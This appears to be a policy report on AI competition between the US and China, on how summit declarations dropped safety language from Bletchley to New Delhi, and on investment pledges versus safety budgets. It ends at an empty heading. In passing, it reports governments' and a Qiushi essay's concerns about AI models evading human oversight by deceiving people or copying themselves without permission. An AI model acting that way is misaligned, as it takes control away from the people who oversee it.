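The evidence for competition is strong, particularly in chips. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chan (2026) testified to Congress, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, published by the Brookings Institution, that the restrictions shocked Chinese officials into trying to build almost the whole supply chain at home. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers had nearly 41%. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls.

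American policy has been inconsistent. The government allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States isn't always racing. In November 2026 it tightened controls with a rule requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to get around the earlier controls.

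Competition on this scale does not rule out safety commitments. Chan advised Congress on how to win in AI, and in the same testimony recommended that the United States and China consider common safety protocols and communication channels. One practical reason to do so is that criminals can combine American and Chinese models and exploit whichever has the weaker safeguards, so weak safeguards in one country also put the other at risk.

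### A single finish line is unproven

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than reach AGI. Chinese companies concentrate on cheaper models, wide adoption and robots. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Chinese robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A country could lead in these areas while trailing in the most capable models, so there may be several races with different winners.

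This partly reflects what China can afford. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, less than a tenth of what the biggest American technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. China's priorities might change if it had more chips. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already talk about reaching AGI.

The contrast also fits American companies better than the American government. The White House defines victory as having the largest AI ecosystem, a goal with no single moment of achievement like the Moon landing, and it describes slow adoption as a bottleneck. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a critic of race framing who argues that the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. The European Commission, which few people consider a contender, does write of advancing "towards Artificial General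 Intelligence".

The AI race could have a finish line even if governments aren't aiming for it. If AI systems became good enough to speed up their own improvement, an intelligence explosion might give the first country to reach that point a lead that nobody could close. Chinese officials have evidently considered this possibility. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing sees AI only as an industrial tool. But a government that believes an intelligence explosion is possible could respond with restraint or by racing, and one essay isn't enough to tell which Beijing would choose.

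The American lead over China has been short so far. Abiri cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the best American model's advantage on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. Scores on such a test must converge as both countries' models approach full marks, so the narrowing exaggerates how far China had caught up. In April 2026 Chan still put China's best models "several months or more" behind and saw a clear American lead in mathematics, coding and long tasks.

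The United States therefore still leads, but not decisively. When test scores rise as fast as they have on FrontierMath, a model six months behind could be much weaker. But a rival that can match each advance within months has not lost the race in the sense the White House plan suggests.

### What safety rules cost

The American lead depends heavily on money and chips, which safety rules affect only indirectly. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. The US government can therefore influence the lead without weakening any safety rule at home.

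Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan also thinks it explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese researchers have published innovations of their own.

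The accusation that Chinese companies closed the gap by distilling American models weakens the argument against one-sided restraint. If these companies depend mainly on copying, a pause by American developers would slow them down too, because they would have nothing better to copy. If Chan is right, China would slow down less, and the worry about restraint is stronger.

Chinese developers also work under rules. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass security assessments before offering many generative AI services to the public. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose account Abiri repeats. The rules are largely about political content, and regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing, so they are weak evidence of how much preventing catastrophes would burden developers. The Baidu case also suggests that rules can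 affect who leads, because a six-month delay is about as long as some estimates of the whole gap between the United States and China.

Abiri argues, mostly with examples from other industries, that good rules can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator let selected firms test new products under supervision, and they won approval 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But these examples compare a slow regulator with a faster one, so they don't show that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones. Abiri also accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis cost banks more than $50 billion a year.

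How far a safety commitment sets a country back in the race depends on what its government promises. A pause or a limit on computing power is meant to slow development, so a government can reasonably fear falling behind unless its rivals accept the same restriction. Testing before release, incident reports and research on controlling AI need not delay a developer for long. The White House included testing and control research in its own plan for winning the race, so it is hard to argue that the United States would lose its lead by promising the same measures in an international declaration.

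## How the wording on safety changed from Bletchley to New Delhi

The governments at the first two summits promised to work on testing and safety research. In Paris in February 2025 they promised much less, and the text they endorsed in New Delhi a year later contains neither "risk" nor "safety". Competition between governments is one of several possible reasons for the change. Some drafts of the Paris and New Delhi texts have become public, and they rule out a few of the simpler explanations of who removed what.

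### What governments promised at each summit

In the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories name two main sources of danger from frontier AI: people who deliberately misuse it, and systems that don't do what humans intend. They worry especially about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They make only modest promises themselves, resolving to cooperate on identifying and understanding the risks, to act on them "as appropriate", and to support an international network of safety research. They give the heaviest duty to the developers of unusually powerful systems, who have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, including by testing them. The declaration sets no deadline for any of this, though the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024.

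The leaders in Seoul endorsed a shorter text, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". They supported creating AI safety institutes and having them cooperate, but did not describe any particular catastrophe.

Their ministers were much more specific the next day. Their statement, which the Australian government reproduces in full, describes two kinds of model that could pose severe risks. One could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The other could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model would be severely dangerous without added safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, less than nine months later. Governments set themselves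 no other deadline for a safety measure at any of the four summits.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, called defining these thresholds a key next step for the summits. But the Paris statement, in the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, does not mention them. Its signatories commend the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they mention are to "information integrity", such as false or manipulated content. They write more about energy, jobs and access to AI.

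One of the seven thematic sections in the New Delhi text, "Secure and Trusted AI", deals with security. In the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks which anyone may use voluntarily. Six times they "take note" of an initiative, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges the initiative without promising to support it. The ministry lists 90 countries, three more than the Indian embassy's earlier list, which did not include Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

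| Text | Risk named | Action promised on safety | Main verbs | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Misuse and loss of control, possibly catastrophic | Study the risks together; build national policies based on risk | Affirm, resolve | Governments; developers for testing | None, beyond meeting again in 2024 |
| Seoul, leaders | A "broad range of risks" | Cooperate on safety research through institutes | Recognise, support, strive | Governments and their institutes | None |
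| Seoul, ministers | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Identify risk thresholds; share test data | Recognise, plan, resolve | Governments, with companies and researchers | Threshold proposals before the Paris summit |
| Paris, 2025 | Harm to information integrity | Keep addressing that harm; continue work on transparency | Commend, note | The signatories, in general | None |
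| New Delhi | None; "potential security aspects" | None | Recognise, note, take note | Mainly industry, voluntarily | None |

In Seoul, ministers used the word "committed" four times: about supporting innovation, making AI resources available, promoting education and advancing the technology. They never used it about safety, where they wrote that they "recognize" a role or "plan" to act. Officials choose such verbs carefully because critics will later quote them. The wording shows that governments were already reluctant to commit themselves on safety in 2024, when it was still the first heading in their statement.

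### One sentence in two versions

At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them is especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The wording is similar enough that the New Delhi drafters may have adapted the Bletchley sentence, although "deepening our understanding" is also a stock phrase.

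The biggest change is from "risks" to "security aspects". If a government names a risk, people can ask how likely it is, how bad it would be and who should prevent it. "Security aspects" is so vague that it might mean only that companies should protect their models from hackers, whereas the governments at Bletchley also feared that humans might lose control of the models.

The New Delhi version also drops the "actions to address them", leaving only the understanding. It replaces "especially urgent", which is a reason to act now, with the weaker "remains important". At Bletchley, governments attributed the urgency to the rapid and uncertain rate of change in AI. That rate had hardly slowed by February 2026, so by their own reasoning the matter should have become more urgent.

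The New Delhi wording is also grammatically weaker. Urgency is the main point of the Bletchley sentence, but in New Delhi the same thought is the opening phrase of a long sentence that goes on to praise voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation".

A more generous reading is that "security" now covers much of what "safety" used to. Britain's institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and still examines advanced models. Chinese barely distinguishes the two. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of how the United States, the EU and China discuss AI governance, translates *anquan* as both "security" and "safety". A Chinese official reading the two declarations in translation might not notice the change. But Chinese has an ordinary word for risk, so translation can't explain the absence of "risk".

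### What a word count shows

The table below shows how often each word occurs per 1,000 words, rounded to the nearest whole number. The counts cover the body of each official text, excluding headings and lists of countries. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", but "safety" does not include "safe", and "innovation" does not include "innovative".

| Text | Length in words | Risk | Safety | Innovation | Growth | Voluntary |
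|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 16 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Seoul, leaders | 682 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul, ministers | 1,771 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi | 891 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 11 |

The word "risk" almost disappeared in the Paris declaration, and "voluntary" became common only a year later, in New Delhi. The two changes may have separate causes.

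The table gives little support to the idea that governments simply replaced talk of safety with talk of growth. "Growth" is rare throughout, and use of "innovation" has hardly changed since Seoul. Anda Bologa of the research group CEPA describes the core promise of New Delhi as growth and diffusion, and diffusion fits the wording better. "Adoption" appears six times in the New Delhi text and never in Bletchley's.

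The documents are short, so small rates mean little. One more "risk" in the Paris statement would have doubled its score. Names also inflate the figures. The Seoul leaders' text scores slightly higher on "safety" than the Bletchley Declaration, but half of its eight uses of the word are in terms such as "AI Safety Summit" and "AI safety institutes", and it contains much less about actual dangers.

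A word count also cannot measure how much a text requires. All five texts were voluntary, including the three that did not use the word. Using it ten times in New Delhi did not change any government's legal position, though the repetition suggests that some governments wanted to be very sure they were not bound.

The New Delhi text also lacks the words "safe", "harm" and "threat". All three are unlikely to be missing by accident from nearly 900 words about AI policy, so the drafters probably avoided them.

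A government can avoid the word "safety" in a declaration and still work on it. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points out that in April 2025, two months after the United States declined to sign the declaration in Paris, the White House budget office told federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

### How a declaration gets written

The host country usually writes the first draft and revises it in response to other governments' comments. There is no vote. Each government decides whether to sign, so a host that wants everyone to sign has to satisfy the most reluctant government. The easiest way is usually to delete whatever that government dislikes, because few others will refuse to sign over a missing sentence. Britain was an exception in Paris, where its stated reasons for refusing to sign included a lack of "practical clarity on global governance",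 according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

The EU's internal papers record some of this process, because the European Commission needs the approval of member states before it endorses such a text. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the dates for the Paris statement. On 2 December 2024, the Council, which represents the member states, authorised the Commission to negotiate. National officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and could send written comments. The Commission submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened.

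The news site Transformer published a leaked draft from 30 January in full. Transformer's *Leaked* quotes Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, as saying the draft offered "effectively nothing except for platitudes". The draft's paragraph on trust and safety is identical to the one that governments endorsed.

Negotiators were still adjusting other sentences. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), in a version dated 7 February, says that participants have "worked towards a mapping" of areas of AI governance. The published statement uses the leaked draft's vaguer wording, which says only that participants take note of discussions elsewhere. The 7 February version also has a footnote limiting the text to civil uses of AI. If any government made a late attempt to strengthen the safety paragraph,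 it failed.

Preparation for New Delhi was shorter, at least on the European side. *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), a Council paper, is dated 15 January, only five weeks before the summit. By 10 February the Council was circulating a "revised" text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), and three days later it sent out *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) for approval.

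India then delayed publication by a day. On 20 February its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 participants had signed and explained, "We are just trying to maximize the number" (Arab News, *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*, 2026). The draft of 10 February already lacked the words "risk" and "safety", and almost all the later changes correct spelling and grammar, so the organisers did not weaken the text to collect the last signatures.

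The label "revised" means that at least one earlier draft existed, but none has become public, so it is unclear whether India left out any mention of AI's dangers from the start or another government asked to have it removed.

### Why Paris dropped the language of risk

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) attributes the wider retreat from safety chiefly to the Trump administration, along with geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. But the administration is a poor explanation for the Paris text. France had planned a summit with a broad agenda well before Trump won the election in November 2024. The text was also full of language about diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, which led Transformer to predict that the Americans would not sign. If the French organisers had cut the risks from the text to please Washington,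 they would probably have cut this language too.

France's own wish to compete fits the timing better. As Kraus recounts, France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules, so that European companies could carry Europe's "voice and values in the global race of AI". In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, had warned that the costs of complying with the act "could kill Mistral". France was behind in AI, and its government worried that rules would stop a promising French company from catching up. The government also wanted to use the summit to attract investment to France.

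Lobbying and national ambition are hard to separate here. Mistral had a commercial interest in lighter rules, and the French government could adopt the company's argument because it wanted a domestic competitor to the American firms.

Some of the organisers may also have sincerely doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Others thought the earlier summits had concentrated on the wrong problems. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric focused on existential threats. A government that agreed with them could drop the catastrophic risks for reasons unrelated to competition. But it should then have had more to promise about the harms it did take seriously, and the Paris statement promises little on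 those either. For the effects of AI on jobs and energy, the signatories mainly proposed observatories to gather information.

Another possibility is that declarations no longer needed to describe the risks because scientists were describing them elsewhere. After Bletchley, governments backed an expert assessment of advanced AI, and the ministers in Seoul asked for the full version before the Paris summit. That version, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was the work of more than 90 experts. It was published in January 2025, with a foreword that presented it as a foundation for the discussions in Paris. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in New Delhi.

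The ministers in Seoul referred to these reports, but the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration do not. If governments had deliberately moved the subject into the reports, they would probably have mentioned them. The reports might explain why the Paris text has no paragraph on biological weapons, but not why the thresholds disappeared, since only governments can promise to act on the risks that scientists describe.

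### Why New Delhi went further

The American position explains more of the New Delhi text. The US administration had refused the Paris statement but endorsed this one, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the declaration's support for voluntary measures closely matched American policy. The day before India published the declaration, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings reads the American signature as a sign that the administration may accept cooperation if it is voluntary.

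The other words dropped between Paris and New Delhi support the same conclusion. The Paris declaration referred to human rights, gender equality, diversity, inclusive AI and sustainability, but none of these terms is in the New Delhi text. In Paris, governments had also reaffirmed their support for a United Nations scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) finds it striking that the New Delhi declaration mentions neither, although the dialogue was only five months away. The General Assembly had already created the panel, so few governments should have objected to mentioning it, other than one that rejects global governance.

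This evidence is circumstantial. India may have written a text that suited the United States without being asked to. During the summit, the two governments issued a separate joint declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also wanted to show that a developing country could bring everyone together.

That ambition underlies the explanation that wider participation changed the wording. More than three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley Declaration. Many of the newcomers build no frontier models and worry more about being shut out of AI than about losing control of it. According to Brookings, the turn from safety to diffusion reflects this fear of exclusion. Bologa argues that the drafters deliberately made the New Delhi declaration broad by asking little of the countries that endorsed it.

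Wanting access to AI does not give a government a reason to object to a warning about its dangers. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. All of them except Brazil also backed the detailed ministerial statement in Seoul. A longer list of signatories makes an objection more likely but does not guarantee one.

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, had the same members in 2023 and 2025, so wider participation can't explain the change in its wording on safety. In 2023 it produced a code of conduct that asked AI developers to test for biological threats, among other precautions. In June 2025 it issued a statement on AI and prosperity in which, Kraus found, the word "safety" does not occur. The comparison shows that even a small group of allies could lose interest in the subject. It does not prove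 that Washington was responsible, because several of the countries, including the United States, had new governments by then.

The summits' change of purpose also played a part. According to TIME, governments first intended them to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. Paris had five themes and New Delhi had seven, so safety would have received a smaller share of the text in any case. DFRLab adds that none of the summits was set up to produce binding standards, which is a fair defence against the complaint that New Delhi had no enforcement. It doesn't explain the missing words, because the Bletchley Declaration was just as voluntary and still contains 18 mentions of risk.

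### How much competition explains

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, lists competition with China among the political causes of the shift from safety to action. It says the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in early 2025 intensified that competition. R1 probably came too late to change the Paris text much, because France had chosen the summit's themes by November 2024.

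Rivalry between the United States and China also cannot by itself explain why the wording changed between 2023 and 2025, because the rivalry already existed in 2023. The United States had restricted chip exports to China before the Bletchley summit, and both governments still endorsed the warning of catastrophic harm.

By 2025 more governments were responding to the competition by treating caution as something that would leave them behind. That year NATO's members adopted a plan for taking up new technology faster, which Kraus quotes. They wanted to "win the technology adoption race" and accepted some procedural risk as part of moving quickly. The plan concerned military purchasing, and no summit declaration contains anything so frank. The evidence that competition weakened the wording is fairly good for Paris, because France had fought stricter rules at home out of concern about competition.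 For New Delhi, the strength of the evidence depends largely on how far the text reflects American objections, and drafts written before 10 February 2026 could settle that.

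## Investment pledges and growth goals at the summits

The French government wanted the Paris summit to attract investment as well as signatures for its declaration, and India had the same aim in New Delhi a year later. Investors promised France €109 billion, and an Indian minister said India would receive more than $200 billion, both far more than any government has spent on AI safety.

### What a host gains from investors

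A country that wants to lead in AI, or to depend less on the countries that do, needs data centres and can rarely pay for them alone. A summit brings investors, heads of AI companies and the world's press to one city. At the Paris summit, President Macron used the opportunity to advertise French nuclear power. CSIS recounts that he contrasted Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with France's "plug, baby, plug".

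Seeking investment can crowd out safety commitments, most simply by taking up time on the agenda. Several companies had written safety frameworks to keep promises they made in Seoul, but according to CSIS, none of them presented its framework in Paris, and they used the summit to launch products instead.

The guest lists also grew. Britain capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS judged that this made consensus much harder but helped France attract investors. India opened its summit to 300,000 people, and Brookings found it more like a trade show than a policy conference. There, the US government promoted a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models, with loans from its development and export banks.

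A host may also worry that strict language will scare investors away. A declaration costs companies nothing directly, but investors may read it as a sign of future laws. The worry has some basis. Bloomberg's *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused a data centre project in Britain in April 2026 and blamed energy costs and regulation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, praised Macron for turning a summit about safety into one about "action".

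Leaders want a success to announce, and an investment pledge is easier to secure than a strong declaration because it needs only one willing company, not the agreement of dozens of governments, any of which can refuse. The host can also add many pledges together into a single impressive number, whereas safety work produces no comparable figure.

### The €109 billion for France

In his summit speech, published by the French government website Vie publique, Macron said that the €109 billion was private investment, both foreign and French. He compared it with Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre project announced the month before, calling it "the same ratio" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The two figures are roughly equal per inhabitant, but the French one was about twice as large relative to the economy, though Stargate was a single project and the French total combined many investors' plans.

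The table lists the largest pledges with a stated sum. Most come from a list that Stargardter compiled for Reuters using information from the French presidency and the companies. The range for the United Arab Emirates comes from SiliconANGLE, and the period for Brookfield comes from the Tunisian business magazine Managers.

| Investor | Amount | Period | Status in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
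| United Arab Emirates, through the fund MGX | €30–50 billion | "The years ahead" | A range, with no final sum |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | To 2030 | A plan, with €15 billion for data centres |
| Fluidstack (cloud computing) | €10 billion | First phase to open in 2026 | Memorandum of understanding |
| Amazon | €6 billion | To 2031 | Includes over €1.2 billion pledged in May 2024 |
| Digital Realty (data centres) | Up to €6 billion | None stated | A total that the company might reach |
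| Apollo (investment firm) | $5 billion | None stated | A first instalment, for energy |

If the Emirates invest the full €50 billion, they and Brookfield account for almost two-thirds of the €109 billion. If the Emirates invest only €30 billion, the total could fall by €20 billion, which is more than any other pledge in the table except Brookfield's.

Some of the pledges repeated earlier ones. Amazon had made part of its pledge nine months earlier at Choose France, the government's annual summit for foreign investors. Macron also understated the state's role in some of the investment. The biggest project is a €50 billion data centre campus at Fouju, a village outside Paris, and its backers include France's state investment bank, according to the AFP report *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* (2026).

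When Fluidstack announced its French project, Macron said in a statement published by the company that France must not slow down because "the battle for innovation is happening now". By March 2026 Fluidstack had dropped the project and talks with other bidders for the site had reopened, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). The company had won several larger contracts in the United States, so it seems to have left for better business elsewhere. Nothing in the article suggests that safety rules drove it out.

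Fluidstack's plan to open in 2026 was doubtful from the start, because the fastest grid connection the French network operator offers for sites of this size takes three or four years. The first of these sites is likely to be ready in 2028 or 2029.

The Fouju campus has made more progress. Its backers signed a grid connection agreement in January 2026, and by June they had doubled its planned capacity to 3 gigawatts (GW), about the output of two large nuclear reactors. That month, planners were still explaining the project to worried residents.

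The French government measures progress by the sites and electricity secured for data centres. Its January 2026 press release, *Rencontres des Centres de données*, reported that developers had sought 28.6 GW of power and secured a fifth of it, 5.8 GW, with a site and a commitment to connect it. By June, 11 of the 13 firms that had made promises at the AI summit or at Choose France had a site, according to the Choose France press kit (2026). The press kit gives the secured power as 6 GW in two places and 15 GW in another. The lower figure is more credible because it fits the January count.

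A site with a promised connection is still far from being a working data centre, and neither set of figures measures how much investors have spent. A later round of pledges suggests that such totals may be only partly firm. Choose France announced €93 billion in June 2026, but Nachez (2026), in *Choose France 2026*, found that only €45 billion of it was a firm contractual commitment, all from the Japanese company SoftBank. The rest consisted of maximum amounts, conditional promises and multi-year plans.

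### The EU's €200 billion

At the Paris summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. More than 60 companies and investors in the EU AI Champions Initiative had already pledged to invest €150 billion of this over five years. The Commission added the other €50 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

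The Commission planned to take its first contributions from existing EU programmes, such as the research programme Horizon Europe. At least part of the public share was therefore money the EU had already set aside for other digital projects. The private share is hard to check, because investors can count stakes in European AI companies towards the €150 billion even if they would have bought them anyway.

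### The $200 billion for India

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said during the New Delhi summit that he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology within two years. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists the main pledges, which run well past two years. The Indian conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and its rival Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. If both companies spread their spending evenly, they would invest about $50 billion in the first two years, a quarter of what the minister expected.

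Foreign companies promised less for India itself. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the whole global South by 2030, building on $17.5 billion it had committed to India the year before. The investment firm Blackstone led a $600 million investment in an Indian cloud company. Google offered two funds of $30 million each, one for AI in government and one for science.

It is too early to judge these promises by results, because by December 2026 Reliance and Adani would have spent only about a tenth of the totals they pledged, even if they are on schedule.

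Companies also volunteered in New Delhi to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. The testing has some value for safety, since safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. But companies did not agree to limit or halt anything under either commitment. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome included none of this.

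### What governments spend on safety

Public budgets for AI safety are tiny compared with the investment pledges. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, which made it the best-funded body of its kind. Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years. The American institute could spend up to $10 million in 2024. In July 2025 the British institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. France set up an AI evaluation institute ten days before the Paris summit, but it links existing agencies and was given no legal structure of its own.

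The pledges to France were nearly a thousand times Britain's initial £100 million for safety testing, but comparing public spending is fairer because data centres are expensive to build, a testing institute mostly pays salaries, and private investors expect their money back. The French government says in *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) that it has invested more than €2.5 billion in AI research and technology since 2018. That is more than 20 times the initial British budget, and Britain was the most generous funder of safety testing.

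Budgets also show whether a government is supporting the safety work it endorses, since it can sign a declaration on joint safety research without paying for any of it. An institute with no staff can't test a model, whatever its government has signed.

### What governments and others asked of the United Nations

In 2026 the United Nations asked governments, companies, researchers and campaigners what its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance should discuss. It received 1,532 submissions, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

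The result suggests that summit hosts are not unusual among governments in putting growth and access ahead of safety. It does not show that the other governments reject safety. The form, which the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reproduces, let each respondent pick up to four of seven priorities, so a government could choose safety as well as growth and access. The respondents also chose to take part and were not a representative sample.

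Concern about safety also extends beyond rich countries. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other type of respondent. The published summary does not break the rankings down by both region and type of respondent, but with so many submissions from those two continents, many of the people who put safety first probably live there. The divide over priorities may be partly between officials, who have to deliver growth and public services, and citizens who worry about what AI will do to them.

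### The case for access

For many developing countries, access to AI is first a matter of justice. People everywhere have supplied the writing, images and data that developers train their models on, yet most of the computing power is in the United States and China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Geneva meeting that AI, if countries share it widely, "could compress decades of development into years", according to the UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. A safety policy that counts only the harm from using AI leaves out the deaths and lost schooling that result from each year without useful AI in countries with too few doctors and teachers.

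The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of campaign groups, borrows the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate negotiations. It argues that the countries that built AI and profited from it should bear more of the cost of making it safe, and should make up for what they have taken from the South. Poorer countries also have reason to be wary of limits that the leading countries agree on after building their own systems, because those limits may end up protecting their lead.

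A government also needs access to have any say in safety. Without computing power, data and trained staff, it cannot test a foreign model and has to take the developer's word that the model is safe. It also cannot show that a safeguard fails in a local language or judge whether a proposed threshold makes sense, so it has nothing to bargain with at a summit. The UN's *FAQ* accepts that countries with less AI capacity have had little influence on debates that will directly affect their people. The Dialogue's mandate, as the UN describes it, therefore includes building skills and high-performance computing in developing countries. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) also asked for support for local research so that governments in the South can base policy on their own evidence.

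Access through a foreign company may not be enough, because the company or its government could cut off a country that has no other supplier. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued in New Delhi that every government and hospital needs control of "the turn-on and turn-off button" for the AI it relies on. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument, since Mistral sells an alternative to American models.

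This case is strong, but it doesn't justify leaving safety out of a declaration. Safety testing requires much of what developing countries ask for, such as computing power for public researchers and people who can evaluate models. Guterres linked the two when he said that if countries agree on how to test systems, "safety travels with the technology". Governments could use a declaration to promise to pay for testing centres in Nairobi or Dhaka, which would serve both aims.

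The case also does little to justify the investment drives at the summits. The money for France will build data centres there, and Reliance and Adani will build theirs largely for the Indian market. Guterres has pressed for a Global Fund for AI to help poorer countries more directly. Aneja and Gupta object that even the UN tends to assume more access is good in itself, without asking who profits or whether AI improves the public services it is meant to help.

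### Europe postpones its own rules

Governments' pursuit of growth is just as visible in domestic law, where they give up more than the wording of a declaration. On 11 February 2025, the day von der Leyen announced InvestAI, the Commission published a work programme that withdrew its 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive. The directive would have helped people harmed by AI win compensation by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm.

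The Commission said it made the decision because it saw no prospect of agreement between the member states and the European Parliament. Officials must have prepared the decision before the summit, so events in Paris can't explain it. However, both announcements fit the same policy of making Europe more attractive to AI companies.

The 16-month delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules has a clearer link to investors. In July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, the group behind the €150 billion, organised an open letter in which the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on parts of the act for two years. In November the Commission proposed a delay, which moved the start of the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

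The delay also had a practical reason. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, which made the rules hard to comply with. Even a government indifferent to growth might have agreed to wait. The high-risk rules mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and education. The act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models had begun in August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them. The delay therefore weakens protection against everyday harms more than against the catastrophic risks that governments described at Bletchley.

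### Did the pledges displace safety?

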